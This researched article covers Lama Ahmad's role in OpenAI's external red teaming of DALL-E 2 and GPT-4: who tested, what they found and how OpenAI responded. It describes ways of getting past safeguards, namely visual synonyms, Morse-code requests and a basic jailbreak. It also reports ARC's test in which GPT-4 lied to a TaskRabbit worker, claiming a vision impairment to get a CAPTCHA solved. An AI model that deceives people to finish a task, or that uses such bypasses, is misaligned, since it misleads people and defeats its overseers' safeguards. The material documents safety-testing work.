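# Lama Ahmad and the external red teaming of DALL-E 2 and GPT-4

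## Lama Ahmad's role and what external red teaming is

Lama Ahmad is a policy researcher who led OpenAI's expert testing of GPT-4, the language model that the company released in March 2023. A year earlier she had co-written OpenAI's public account of the risks of DALL-E 2, a system that turns written descriptions into images. For both products, OpenAI invited people from outside the company to look for harmful behaviour before launch. Red teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in a system by testing it as an adversary or a demanding user would. It is external when the testers come from outside the developer, usually at the developer's invitation and on its terms. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) trace the company's use of external red teaming back to DALL-E 2. OpenAI developed the practice over these two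 launches.

### Ahmad's credits

The DALL-E 2 document, *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations*, came out in April 2022. Ahmad and colleagues cite it as the work of Pamela Mishkin, Lama Ahmad, Miles Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry, all OpenAI staff. The names after Mishkin's are in alphabetical order, so Ahmad's second place probably doesn't indicate how much of the work she did. The citation lists her as an author but gives her no title in the testing itself. When OpenAI cited the document a year later in its *GPT-4 System Card*, it listed only itself as the author.

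OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits Ahmad more specifically. It lists her among the core contributors under "Evaluation & analysis" as "Expert red teaming & adversarial testing program lead". She also appears in three longer lists: one for safety and policy evaluations, one for the system card and the analysis of broader impacts, and one for the roughly sixty OpenAI employees who did adversarial testing themselves.

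The colleagues listed with Ahmad led related work. Sandhini Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger co-led the system card, the document in which OpenAI reported the model's risks and the testing. Tyna Eloundou and Kai Xiao co-led safety evaluations. Michael Lampe led the evaluations on privacy, and Mishkin led those on economic impact and overreliance (people trusting the model more than they should). Sarah Shoker is the only person listed under a separate heading for red teaming on non-proliferation, international humanitarian law and national security. Agarwal is also listed as "launch safety lead" in the deployment section, where Ahmad does not appear.

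Ahmad's title comes from this contribution list, not the system card's credits. OpenAI included the card in the technical report and also published it separately, with the company as sole author. In the acknowledgements, OpenAI thanked the outside testers, the readers of drafts and Microsoft, but did not name Ahmad.

She kept the role after GPT-4. Later in 2023 OpenAI added image input to the model, and OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) lists Ahmad as "Red teaming lead". The same credits also list three "red teaming leaders": Ahmad, Rosie Campbell and Ashyana-Jasmine Kachra. So by then, if not earlier, several people shared the leadership.

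Such lines are good evidence that OpenAI held Ahmad responsible for the program, but not of who picked the individual testers, chose the areas of risk, judged which findings needed a fix, or approved the release. OpenAI wrote the system card in the first person plural ("We selected these areas") and didn't attribute any of those choices to a particular person. The order of names in the contribution list doesn't help identify who made them, because OpenAI sorted every list alphabetically. The list is also OpenAI's own division of credit among its employees, and nobody outside the company can check it.

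Ahmad's work at OpenAI went beyond red teaming. In March 2024 she gave a talk to the OpenAI Forum, a community the company runs for people from many professions. According to the short biography on the talk's page, OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), she was on the Policy Research team and led work on "external assessments of the impacts of AI systems on society". This work also covered the Researcher Access Program (which lets outside researchers use OpenAI's models for their studies), third-party assessment and auditing, and projects to gather public input.

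### What counts as red teaming

The term "red teaming" comes from security, where a red team attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weak points before a real attacker does. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI used a similar definition from a 2020 report by Brundage and many co-authors, including Krueger and Sastry. It says a red team looks for flaws in "a plan, organization, or technical system" and tries to adopt "an attacker's mindset and methods".

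OpenAI later used its own definition of red teaming, which does not mention an attacker. Its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, a submission to the US standards agency, describes red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". Ahmad also took this broader view in her Forum talk. According to OpenAI's summary, she said that the practice came from cybersecurity but had evolved to suit AI, and that it covers normal use as well as misuse. A red team should look for wrong answers to honest questions, which someone thinking like a network intruder would not find.

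Her examples in the talk were mostly about images. One was the "visual synonym", a wording that avoids a restricted term but still produces the restricted kind of picture. Another was inpainting, the DALL-E feature that lets a user change part of an existing image. She said its risks needed to be assessed both qualitatively and quantitatively. Findings like these can lead to mitigations, or measures that lower a risk. Ahmad mentioned changes to the model, safeguards around it such as keyword blocklists, and new usage policies.

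She also called red teaming a "full stack policy challenge". In a longer write-up, also titled *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), OpenAI explained that this work starts when a model is still an idea and needs many teams inside and outside the company. During questions, people raised the concern that safeguards might make models too cautious to be useful in the life sciences and healthcare. Ahmad answered that red teaming is a measurement tool for tracking risks over time, not a definitive solution.

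The second half of that answer seems right, because finding a flaw does not fix it, and someone still has to decide how much usefulness to give up for the fix. "Measurement" is a little generous, though. When an expert gets a model to produce something dangerous, OpenAI learns that the failure is possible, but it needs a different kind of test to learn how often ordinary users would encounter it. These may also not be her exact words, because these pages paraphrase her. The longer write-up describes DALL-E 3 as an early effort and ChatGPT as a later one, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and DALL-E 3 in autumn 2023.

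OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the GPT-4 card that it was using the term loosely. It said its testing included red teaming in the sense of probing the organisation's resilience to attack, but also a good deal of "stress testing" and "boundary testing", which look for edge cases and other ways a system might fail and cause harm. It called all of this "red teaming" for simplicity and because it had used the phrase with the outside experts. It said it was working on clearer terminology, partly to reduce confusion and "especially to avoid false assurances", and cited advice on this from Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who also commented on drafts of the card.

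The worry about false assurance is practical, because a reader with a security background may take "we red teamed the model" to mean that skilled attackers with a defined target made a determined attempt on it. In the GPT-4 card, the phrase could equally mean that a specialist in education or law spent some time trying questions and wrote down what went wrong. Both are worth doing, but they support different conclusions about how safe the product is. The clearer vocabulary did not replace the old term. Twenty months later, Ahmad and colleagues still used "red teaming" in their paper's title and described it as an umbrella term for several emerging methods.

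### Who does the testing, and how

Ahmad and colleagues classify those methods in two ways, first by who does the testing. An internal red team consists of the developer's own staff. It can start early and work on material that the company will not show to outsiders for legal or commercial reasons. External red teamers bring knowledge that the staff may lack, for instance of medicine, law or the politics of a particular region. They are also more independent of the company, which, according to the white paper, makes the results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

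External testers are only partly independent, because the developer usually chooses them, decides which version of the model they see and writes their instructions. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which the white paper quotes, defines AI red teaming as often done "in collaboration with developers of AI". An outside expert working on these terms has more freedom than an employee, but much less than an auditor with a right to inspect whatever they like.

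Red teaming also varies in how the testing is done. In manual red teaming, a person writes the prompts (the instructions or questions given to the model), reads the responses and judges them. In automated red teaming, software produces the prompts, often with the help of another AI model, and sometimes a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, grades the results. People can also combine the two by writing a first set of prompts by hand and having a model generate many more like them. OpenAI has used all three approaches. In her March 2024 talk, Ahmad said that automation was increasingly useful but that human experts were crucial for risks it might miss. That November, she and her co-authors wrote that the value of each method keeps changing as models become more useful for red teaming.

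Automated evaluation, which is easily confused with automated red teaming, is a repeatable test in which software sends prompts to a model and scores its answers. It tracks failures the developer already knows about. For GPT-4, OpenAI built such evaluations for hate speech, self-harm advice and advice on illegal acts so that it could compare successive versions of the model during training. These evaluations can measure how often the model fails, which a single expert's discovery cannot, but only on the prompts in the test. Red teaming often comes first, because somebody has to find a new kind of failure before anyone can write a test for it.

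### System cards

Most of what the public knows about the two exercises comes from system cards, in which a developer publishes a system's risks, the tests it ran before release and the safeguards it added. System cards grew out of the "model card", which researchers proposed in 2019 as a short, standard description of a single model. OpenAI acknowledged this origin in the GPT-4 card and explained that the "system" includes rules on use, limits on access and monitoring for abuse as well as the model.

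OpenAI filed the DALL-E 2 document online under the name "system-card", although the phrase is not in its title, and the *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to it there. The opening lines of the DALL-E 2 document, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, say that it covers "initial findings on potential risks associated with DALL·E 2" and the mitigations.

Developers choose what goes into their system cards. OpenAI warned in the GPT-4 card that it was not comprehensive and that the company had cherry-picked the examples to illustrate particular concerns. A card can also change after publication. The separate file of the GPT-4 card now has a passage about people using Morse code to get image requests past GPT-4's refusals and on to DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released about half a year after GPT-4. In *AI System Disclosures*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration counts system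 cards among the useful forms of structured disclosure, but cautions that disclosure in no standard form, at the discloser's discretion, does less for accountability than standard, regular disclosure. The DALL-E 2 and GPT-4 cards are discretionary. They are reliable on what OpenAI chose to report about its process, but much weaker as a guide to what it left out.

### Before DALL-E 2

In a footnote, Ahmad and colleagues credit OpenAI's "preliminary risk assessments" of two earlier models with laying the groundwork for external red teaming. The models were GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and Codex, a 2021 model that writes computer code. In the announcement of Ahmad's talk, *Red Teaming AI Systems*, OpenAI said its approach had since grown from "a focus on internal adversarial testing" to work with a group of outside experts.

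The timing of outside scrutiny also changed. Scholars had probed GPT-3 for bias while a limited group of vetted developers and companies could already use the model commercially. In 2021, a Vox journalist asked Agarwal whether that order made sense. She replied in the resulting article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, that "so far, our strategy has been to have it happen in parallel", and that perhaps this should change for future models. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI brought in 23 outside researchers before opening the preview.

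## DALL-E 2: 23 outside researchers in early 2022

OpenAI invited the 23 researchers in February 2022, about two months before it unveiled DALL-E 2, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). In *AI made these stunning images. Here’s why experts are worried*, a CNN Business article from that summer, Metz reports that Ahmad, OpenAI's policy research program manager, led the company's work with the outside experts. This is a larger role than her authorship of the risk document shows, though it is a journalist's description and not a formal credit.

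Ahmad described the group later that year in *The Cat Is Out of the Bag*, an interview published by KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. She said OpenAI had worked with researchers from universities, other academic institutions and civil society organisations. They looked at disinformation, bias, violent content and harmful imagery around children, among other things. She said they helped OpenAI develop its mitigations and checked that these worked.

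The researchers did most of the red teaming by hand, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). DALL-E 2 could produce new pictures from a description, make variations on an existing picture, or change part of one through inpainting. Inpainting was a new way of using such a system and brought its own risk, because a small edit can make an accurate photograph misleading.

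The testers had no access to the training data, hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. They could see that the model produced a stereotype but couldn't look up which images it had learned it from or check what OpenAI had removed.

### What the testers found

Much of what is public about their findings comes from the press. WIRED's *DALL-E 2 Creates Incredible Images—and Biased Ones You Don't See*, by Khari Johnson, drew on conversations with about half of the 23 in May 2022. Early tests had shown that the model defaulted to white men, sexualised women and reinforced racial stereotypes. One tester who tried prompts such as a photo of an angry man got men of colour eight times out of eight.

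The result is hard to attribute to luck, even though eight is a small number and the tester chose which prompts to try and which to tell a reporter about. If the model had produced men of colour half the time, a run of eight would come up about once in 256 tries, and the model usually tended to produce white men. Maarten Sap, a tester who studies stereotypes in AI models, told WIRED that he had seen a similar pattern, in which non-white people often appeared when the prompt attached a negative adjective to a person.

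OpenAI published some examples of bias itself. According to Metz, its risk document showed that the prompt "nurse" produced pictures of people who all appeared to be women with stethoscopes, while the people shown for "CEO" all appeared to be men and were nearly all white. The document also included pictures for "lawyer" and "flight attendant", which Vox reproduced, and for "builder", which America's Black Holocaust Museum's *No quick fix* mentions. These examples show that the problem existed, but not how common it was. Users began to report signs of bias soon after the April launch, so the problem the testers had found also appeared in ordinary use.

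Most of the bias came from the training images, but one of OpenAI's safety measures had added to it. Before training, the company had filtered out violent and sexual pictures. Ahmad explained to Metz that women appear more often than men in sexual content, so a filter for such content also removes many pictures of women. The model trained on the filtered images then generated fewer images of women in general. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes reweighting images as well as removing them, giving some of the remaining pictures more influence during training. Reweighting can correct an imbalance caused by a filter, but it can't remove the bias in the original collection of internet images.

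Researchers also had no agreed way to measure bias in AI. Ahmad told Metz that they were still learning how to do it. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, made the same complaint to Vox and called for standard metrics. The testers could therefore show OpenAI striking examples, but nobody had a score that would show when the model was fair enough to release.

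### Visual synonyms

The testing also exposed a weakness in DALL-E 2's prompt filters. They blocked requests they recognised as breaking OpenAI's content policy, which barred anything harmful or not "G-rated" (suitable for all ages). Users could get around them with a visual synonym, which describes something harmless that looks like the forbidden thing. Most viewers would take the resulting picture for the forbidden thing. Ahmad later gave visual synonyms as one of her examples in her Forum talk.

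The trick works because the filter checks words, while the harm is in the picture. Banning more words helps only a little, because visual synonyms use ordinary words, and banning those would block many legitimate requests. Checking the finished picture is a better defence in principle, but the software then has to distinguish harmful pictures from ones that merely resemble something harmful, and human viewers can disagree about which are which.

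OpenAI knew about the problem of visual synonyms by the time of the launch. Fawzi's newsletter issue *DALL·E 2* includes them in a summary of the risks that the company had listed. In 2023, OpenAI reported in the DALL·E 3 card that early versions of that model were also vulnerable to them.

### Trusted users first

One of the testers' main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so. When the preview opened in April, about 400 people could use DALL-E 2, only for non-commercial purposes. Vox described them as OpenAI employees and board members, along with academics and creative people the company had picked.

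This is the clearest case of OpenAI following the testers' advice, but OpenAI was already in the habit of staging releases and had also started GPT-3 with a limited group. The DALL-E 2 release was stricter because it banned commercial use, while the first GPT-3 customers could build products on that model. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have been as strict without the red team.

The most restricted stage was short. On 18 May, Joanne Jang of OpenAI announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that the company would begin admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist. She wrote that OpenAI had improved its text filters and tuned its automated system for detecting and responding to violations, and she attributed these changes to what it had learned from working with the preview's users. The red team had tested the safeguards earlier and may also have contributed,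 but the announcement doesn't separate the two groups' effects.

Jang also reported that users had made more than 3 million images, and that OpenAI's systems or users had flagged less than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible. Even if people had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, that would mean fewer than 1,500 flagged images and about 450 confirmed violations.

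The low rate is mildly reassuring about deliberate misuse by a small, selected group of people who knew OpenAI was watching. It is much weaker evidence about bias, because a picture of a white male chief executive breaks no content rule, and a reviewer looking for violations would have no reason to count it.

### The dispute over faces

Several testers wanted OpenAI to release DALL-E 2 without the ability to generate human faces. Sap told WIRED that the testing had found enough risks that perhaps the model shouldn't generate people or anything photorealistic. A tester who asked not to be named said that OpenAI's ethics staff had been responsive to concerns, but the tester opposed releasing a model that could generate faces.

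Their position had considerable merit. Nearly all the bias findings concerned pictures of people, and so did some of the most worrying forms of deception, such as fake photographs of politicians. A model that couldn't produce faces would have avoided much of both, even if the problem of bias remained unsolved. But it would also have prevented some harmless uses. For instance, Hertzmann (2022) describes in *Creative Explorations with DALL-E 2* trying to make a picture for a roboticist who wanted to appear in it with a robot.

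OpenAI chose a weaker set of limits:

- It asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces.
- It used technical measures to stop the model from producing photorealistic faces of real people, including public figures.
- It did not let users upload pictures of people for editing.

Ahmad told KQED that the upload ban was a deliberate effort to combat misinformation and disinformation about people. Jang linked the request about sharing to OpenAI's work on the biases the model had inherited from its training data.

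The request could slow the spread of bad images, but it didn't stop people from generating them, and it depended on users complying. Hertzmann complied, and wrote in May that he had tried various visual styles partly because of the request and partly because DALL-E 2 struggled with realism in complicated scenes. Jang wrote that OpenAI believed the request had been effective in limiting potential harm, but didn't say how many people had ignored it.

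In late June, OpenAI began letting users post photorealistic faces on social media. Metz reports that the company first added safety features, including one to prevent users from generating images of public figures. The restriction on sharing had lasted less than three months, and OpenAI never adopted the ban on generating faces that some testers had requested.

Marcelo Rinesi, a tester from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, got the impression that the process served to limit OpenAI's liability. His impression doesn't prove a motive, and OpenAI did act on some of the advice, but it could have wanted both better safeguards and the protection of having consulted experts. The dispute over faces fits that reading fairly well, since OpenAI took advice that delayed wide access but rejected advice that would have removed a major feature.

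Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research and one of Ahmad's co-authors on the risk document, defended the limited release to Vox. He argued that letting a small group use the model would reveal problems that researchers couldn't foresee, and that this "contact with reality" was valuable. Vox's journalist answered that many of the problems were already known, so the chance of finding more was a weak reason to launch.

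Brundage's argument is strongest for misuse, where users keep inventing new tricks, and weaker for the stereotypes, which the testers had documented before any preview users logged in. He also acknowledged that some researchers inside the company were excited to release the model because they saw competitors catching up. If that pressure affected the timing, it would also have made it harder for a tester to persuade the company to wait.

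### The July change and the wider beta

In July 2022 OpenAI introduced a technique to make DALL-E 2's images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique applied when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

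The announcement gives the "12x" figure without a baseline. It could mean a rise from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%, which would be very different for someone using the product. The evaluation also measured whether people noticed diversity, not whether the model still paired men of colour with anger or crime. It isn't clear that the technique covered that case, because "an angry man" specifies a gender but not a race.

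OpenAI said that it applied the technique "at the system level", and outside researchers soon found signs of how it worked. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked DALL-E 2 for a person holding a sign, ending the prompt with the words "that says". According to a New Scientist report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the model produced a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". The likely explanation is that software had silently added the word to the end of the prompt and the model rendered it as the sign's text. If so, the technique changed the prompt but not the model's learned associations.

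Later evidence suggests the improvement was partial. According to *Stable Diffusion may amplify biases in its training data*, researchers at Leipzig University and the AI company Hugging Face found in March 2023 that DALL-E 2 still tended to overrepresent men relative to the US workforce. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) describe how some later fixes for image generators still failed to produce diverse subjects, while others added diversity where it was inappropriate. Kai-Wei Chang, an AI researcher at UCLA, had warned in an article from America's Black Holocaust Museum that bias was "not just a technical problem" and involved the social sciences.

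OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a wider beta in the same month as the diversity change. Michigan Public (2022) reported on 20 July that users typed a request and saw four pictures seconds later, and that OpenAI was in a race with Google, Amazon and Facebook. OpenAI removed the waitlist in September.

By then Stable Diffusion had weakened the case for all this caution. It came out shortly after DALL-E 2, with open code that anyone could run. Hany Farid, an expert on faked images at UC Berkeley, told KQED that his lab had it working in about an hour and that it had no guardrails. He praised OpenAI's safeguards as thoughtful but said that in some ways they no longer mattered, because people who wanted harmful pictures could use the other tool. OpenAI had foreseen part of this, acknowledging in a passage of its risk document quoted by Vox that even a harmless preview could motivate others to invest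 more in similar technology.

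## GPT-4: more than 50 experts from August 2022

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, four months after unveiling DALL-E 2, and began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month. The company credits Ahmad with leading this program. More than 50 experts took part before the launch on 14 March 2023, over twice as many as for DALL-E 2. OpenAI needed specialists because people can ask a language model about almost anything, and a layperson often can't tell whether an answer about a subject like chemistry is dangerous or just wrong.

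### Who took part

OpenAI looked mainly for people in 13 fields. Some, such as chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, were obvious places to look for catastrophic misuse. Fields including law, education, healthcare and economics were closer to everyday use. The list also included fairness, disinformation and alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. OpenAI chose these fields partly because earlier models had caused problems in them and users were increasingly interested in them.

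OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that how it chose testers had skewed the group. It selected them for their research or experience, which favoured people with a lot of higher education or time in industry. They also typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought the selection had probably affected how they tested the model on politics and values, and had favoured risks that academics and AI firms already worry about.

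*What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) describes the teams as "hand-picked". That seems mostly right, but at least one tester, the entrepreneur Nathan Labenz, got in by asking whether there was a safety review he could join.

The Financial Times interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), which identifies Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, as the only African tester. Another tester, the human rights researcher Roya Pakzad, tried prompts in English and Farsi and found that GPT-4 made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the card that it had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English and from a US-centric point of view.

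OpenAI thanked 41 testers by name, including Maarten Sap, who had also tested DALL-E 2. It added that taking part did not mean endorsing its deployment plans or policies. The disclaimer was useful because readers could otherwise have assumed that the named experts supported the release.

The testers told Murgia they each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work over several months. Most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If those figures held for 50 people, the testing took between 500 and 2,000 hours and cost at most about $200,000 in fees. That is enough time to find many kinds of failure, but not much to cover 13 fields and several versions of a model.

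### Which versions they tested

OpenAI excluded the base model, which had only learned to predict the next word in a large body of text, from its analysis in the card. It said the expert testers had found it hard to get this model to produce the behaviour they wanted to study. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so a chemist who types a question may get more questions instead of an answer.

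OpenAI gave the experts GPT-4-early, a version tuned to follow instructions but with minimal safety mitigations. Later they also had versions that included some mitigations still in development. These were precursors to GPT-4-launch, the version with further safety training that OpenAI released to the public.

OpenAI first guessed which areas carried the highest risk, had experts test them, and adjusted its priorities as results came in. It repeated this process as it added safeguards. Its own staff did adversarial testing of GPT-4-launch on 10 March 2023, four days before the release, but OpenAI listed only earlier versions as used by the outside experts. The card did not cover image input or custom fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own data.

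### What they found

The testing on weapons covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. Red teamers chose a set of questions and researched them with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that a key danger was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information in terms a non-expert could understand, and that people without scientific training would gain the most from this.

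GPT-4's answers also had serious weaknesses. Many were vague or impractical, or contained errors that could delay an attacker, and longer answers were more likely to be wrong. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory equipment, which are often hard to get. OpenAI didn't publish the number of questions or the average time saved, so it isn't clear how much GPT-4 would help a typical user. The testers weren't trying to estimate how likely anyone was to misuse it.

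GPT-4 was more capable when it could use other software. One tester connected it to tools for searching the chemical literature, planning syntheses and checking suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a leukaemia drug, this system found similar compounds that were for sale. OpenAI warned that someone could use the same method to find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, described a similar set-up to Murgia. He said the model had proposed a possible chemical weapon and, with the added tools, found a place to make it. His account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The extra tools may explain the difference, or OpenAI may have used "biochemical" narrowly. Suggesting a compound is also much easier than showing that it would work.

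The cybersecurity results were less alarming. Experts contracted by OpenAI found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough for the model to process at once. It performed poorly at building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. It was better at helping to deceive people and could draft realistic phishing messages when given background on a target, although it struggled to identify targets itself.

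OpenAI wrote that its red teaming suggested GPT-4 could "rival human propagandists in many domains", especially with a human editor. Testers got GPT-4 to produce plausible plans for setting two factions of a group against each other, and realistic messages tailored to a particular person. In preliminary tests, the model also wrote text in several languages that favoured autocratic governments.

Showing that GPT-4 rivals human propagandists would require giving both the same task and measuring how far each changed readers' minds. OpenAI reported no such comparison from the red team. Earlier research that OpenAI cited had found GPT-3's political appeals nearly as effective as those written by people, so the claim was plausible, but the expert testing supported it less than the wording suggests.

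### From a finding to a fix

In the clearest published example of a fix, an expert asked for a way to make a dangerous chemical at home, explained in terms anyone could follow. GPT-4-early produced the steps, which OpenAI redacted, but GPT-4-launch refused. Between the two versions, OpenAI used the experts' recommendations and training data in its mitigations and collected more data to improve refusals of this kind of request.

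OpenAI changed the model's behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that would rank highly. After this training, the model still mishandled some unsafe requests and refused some harmless ones.

So OpenAI added another reward, using GPT-4 as a grader. The grader followed a written rubric to sort each answer into a category, such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. The training then rewarded refusing harmful requests and answering those known to be safe. OpenAI also used its models to rewrite harmful requests into very similar harmless ones, which helped GPT-4 learn to tell them apart.

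The training data included red teamers' prompts, but most of it came from ordinary users who had consented. OpenAI also added prompts written by models and prompts from other datasets. After these changes, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the previous model. The red team contributed to that improvement, but the figure doesn't show how much. It also doesn't measure what changed while the experts were testing, because it compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-4-launch with GPT-4-early.

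Some of the other fixes were incomplete. When a tester asked for a program to calculate attractiveness from race and gender, both GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch outlined one, with a caveat. OpenAI also published examples of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) that worked on GPT-4-launch. Murgia therefore goes too far in saying that the findings allowed OpenAI to "ensure" such results would not appear in the public version.

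At least one tester's finding seems to have gone unfixed for months. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, a November 2023 essay, Labenz reports that his original prompt for spear-phishing (deceiving one chosen person with tailored messages) had worked on every version of GPT-4 until the new GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it but complied with a subtler version. OpenAI had written in the system card that it trained its models to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests. That training may well have stopped many of them, but Labenz thought OpenAI could have fixed this one at modest cost and had not made it a priority.

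### The Alignment Research Center and the forecasters

Most of the experts looked for answers that a person could misuse. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, instead tested whether GPT-4 could cause harm on its own. OpenAI gave ARC early access to study autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and acquires resources without human help.

ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud computing service with a little money and an account for using a language model, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. It tried parts of the problem separately, such as installing an open-source language model on a new server, making high-level plans and hiring people online.

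In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to block bots). The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then replied to the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker provided the solution.

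The exchange is good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a lie that helped it complete a task, but not that it could have managed the rest of the scheme. OpenAI's brief description doesn't make clear how much ARC's staff helped. ARC concluded from its preliminary experiments that the versions it tested were ineffective at autonomous replication.

ARC tested several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them, and it did not have access to the final version, GPT-4-launch. The final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to the earlier versions' limitations. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a "reliable judgement" about it. The early versions' failures made it less likely that the final version would succeed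 at dangerous tasks, but OpenAI released it before those further tests.

OpenAI also recruited outside forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how different launch plans would affect the risk of AI companies racing each other and lowering their safety standards. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, as would publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and a longer delay would have had drawbacks too, but the company had relevant advice on timing and did not wait another six months.

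### The testers' verdicts

Many of the testers who spoke to the Financial Times thought OpenAI had done a rigorous safety assessment. Sap said the company had done "a pretty darn good job at getting rid of overt toxicity". He had tried hard to get the model to persuade him to go to conversion therapy, including by posing as a religious person, and it kept pushing back. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations studied how GPT-4 might assist a cyberattack on military systems. The detail of its instructions surprised her at first, but she and other security testers found that the responses became considerably safer over time.

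Bias was harder to remove. Sap found that the model's portrayals of different genders still reflected social disparities, and Pakzad found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities even in later versions. This fits with how the training worked, because a grader can easily recognise and reward the refusal of a plainly hateful request, but a stereotype can appear in a helpful answer to an innocent question. OpenAI acknowledged to the newspaper that GPT-4 could still show biases.

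Labenz was much more critical of how OpenAI ran the program. His company, Waymark, makes video advertisements with AI and had early access to GPT-4 as a customer in August 2022. He then moved to the red team. He wrote that it had only about 30 participants, that half were engaged, and that most had little skill in writing prompts. According to him, OpenAI gave them little direction, coaching or feedback. He also wrote that the participants repeatedly underestimated the model, mostly because their prompts kept it from reasoning step by step.

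His count could be consistent with OpenAI's figure of more than 50, because he took part for only about two months near the start, and others may have joined later or worked separately. By his account, he worked 80 hours a week without pay. That comes to over 600 hours, compared with 500 for 50 people working 10 hours each. Someone that committed might well find ordinary participants disengaged. But his complaint about guidance is plausible, because experts in law or medicine had no particular reason to know how to get the best out of a language model in 2022.

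In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Labenz said that OpenAI also told testers not to run benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. He got round this by entering individual questions by hand. He saw three or four versions of GPT-4, which is consistent with OpenAI's description of repeated rounds.

One of those versions had "safety" in its name, and OpenAI told testers to expect it to refuse all the unsafe categories of prompts. It refused a blunt question about killing as many people as possible, but Labenz got it to answer within minutes using a very basic trick. When he reported this, OpenAI's staff said they couldn't reproduce the problem, and he offered them screenshots. This was a poor result for a safety version, but the test took place months before the launch, so it is weak evidence about the model the public received.

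Labenz also asked whether OpenAI had set conditions that GPT-4 had to meet before release. Staff told him they couldn't share that. When he asked how the company would control its next, more powerful models, they said they had a plan but couldn't tell him anything about it. In the card, OpenAI later described the launch as a balance between minimising risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment, but gave no pass mark for the tests. The experts were therefore reporting failures without knowing which ones, if any, would delay the release.

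Unsatisfied, Nathan Labenz spoke to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it. OpenAI then removed him from the red team, telling him it had heard that he was talking to people outside the company. These details come from Labenz's later account. In March 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, he said only that the program eventually wound down. He later explained that he had kept quiet partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. He did not name the staff involved, so it is unclear from his account whether Ahmad had a part in the decision.

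OpenAI had good reason to keep an unreleased model confidential, but a tester who believes the safety process is failing needs to be able to tell someone with authority over it, and a board member seems appropriate. Labenz called for rules to stop companies from cutting off red teamers for reporting concerns. His overall view was more favourable than these episodes suggest. He had supported releasing GPT-4, and two weeks after the launch he said OpenAI had "acquitted itself well" by holding back such a powerful model for six months.

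### Testing after release

Several testers thought the work should continue after the launch. Heather Frase, who had a background in operational tests of major defence systems, tested whether GPT-4 could help people commit crimes. She argued that systems behave differently once people use them in the real world, and she proposed a public ledger of incidents involving language models, similar to the reporting systems for cybersecurity and consumer fraud. Her employer, Georgetown University's CSET, also highlighted the idea.

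OpenAI already planned to monitor use of GPT-4 and learn from it. Frase's ledger would also let outsiders see the incidents and check whether the failures that testers had found before release were still happening. Sara Kingsley, a labour economist on the red team, wanted something for ordinary users as well, and suggested publishing the risks clearly, "like a nutrition label".

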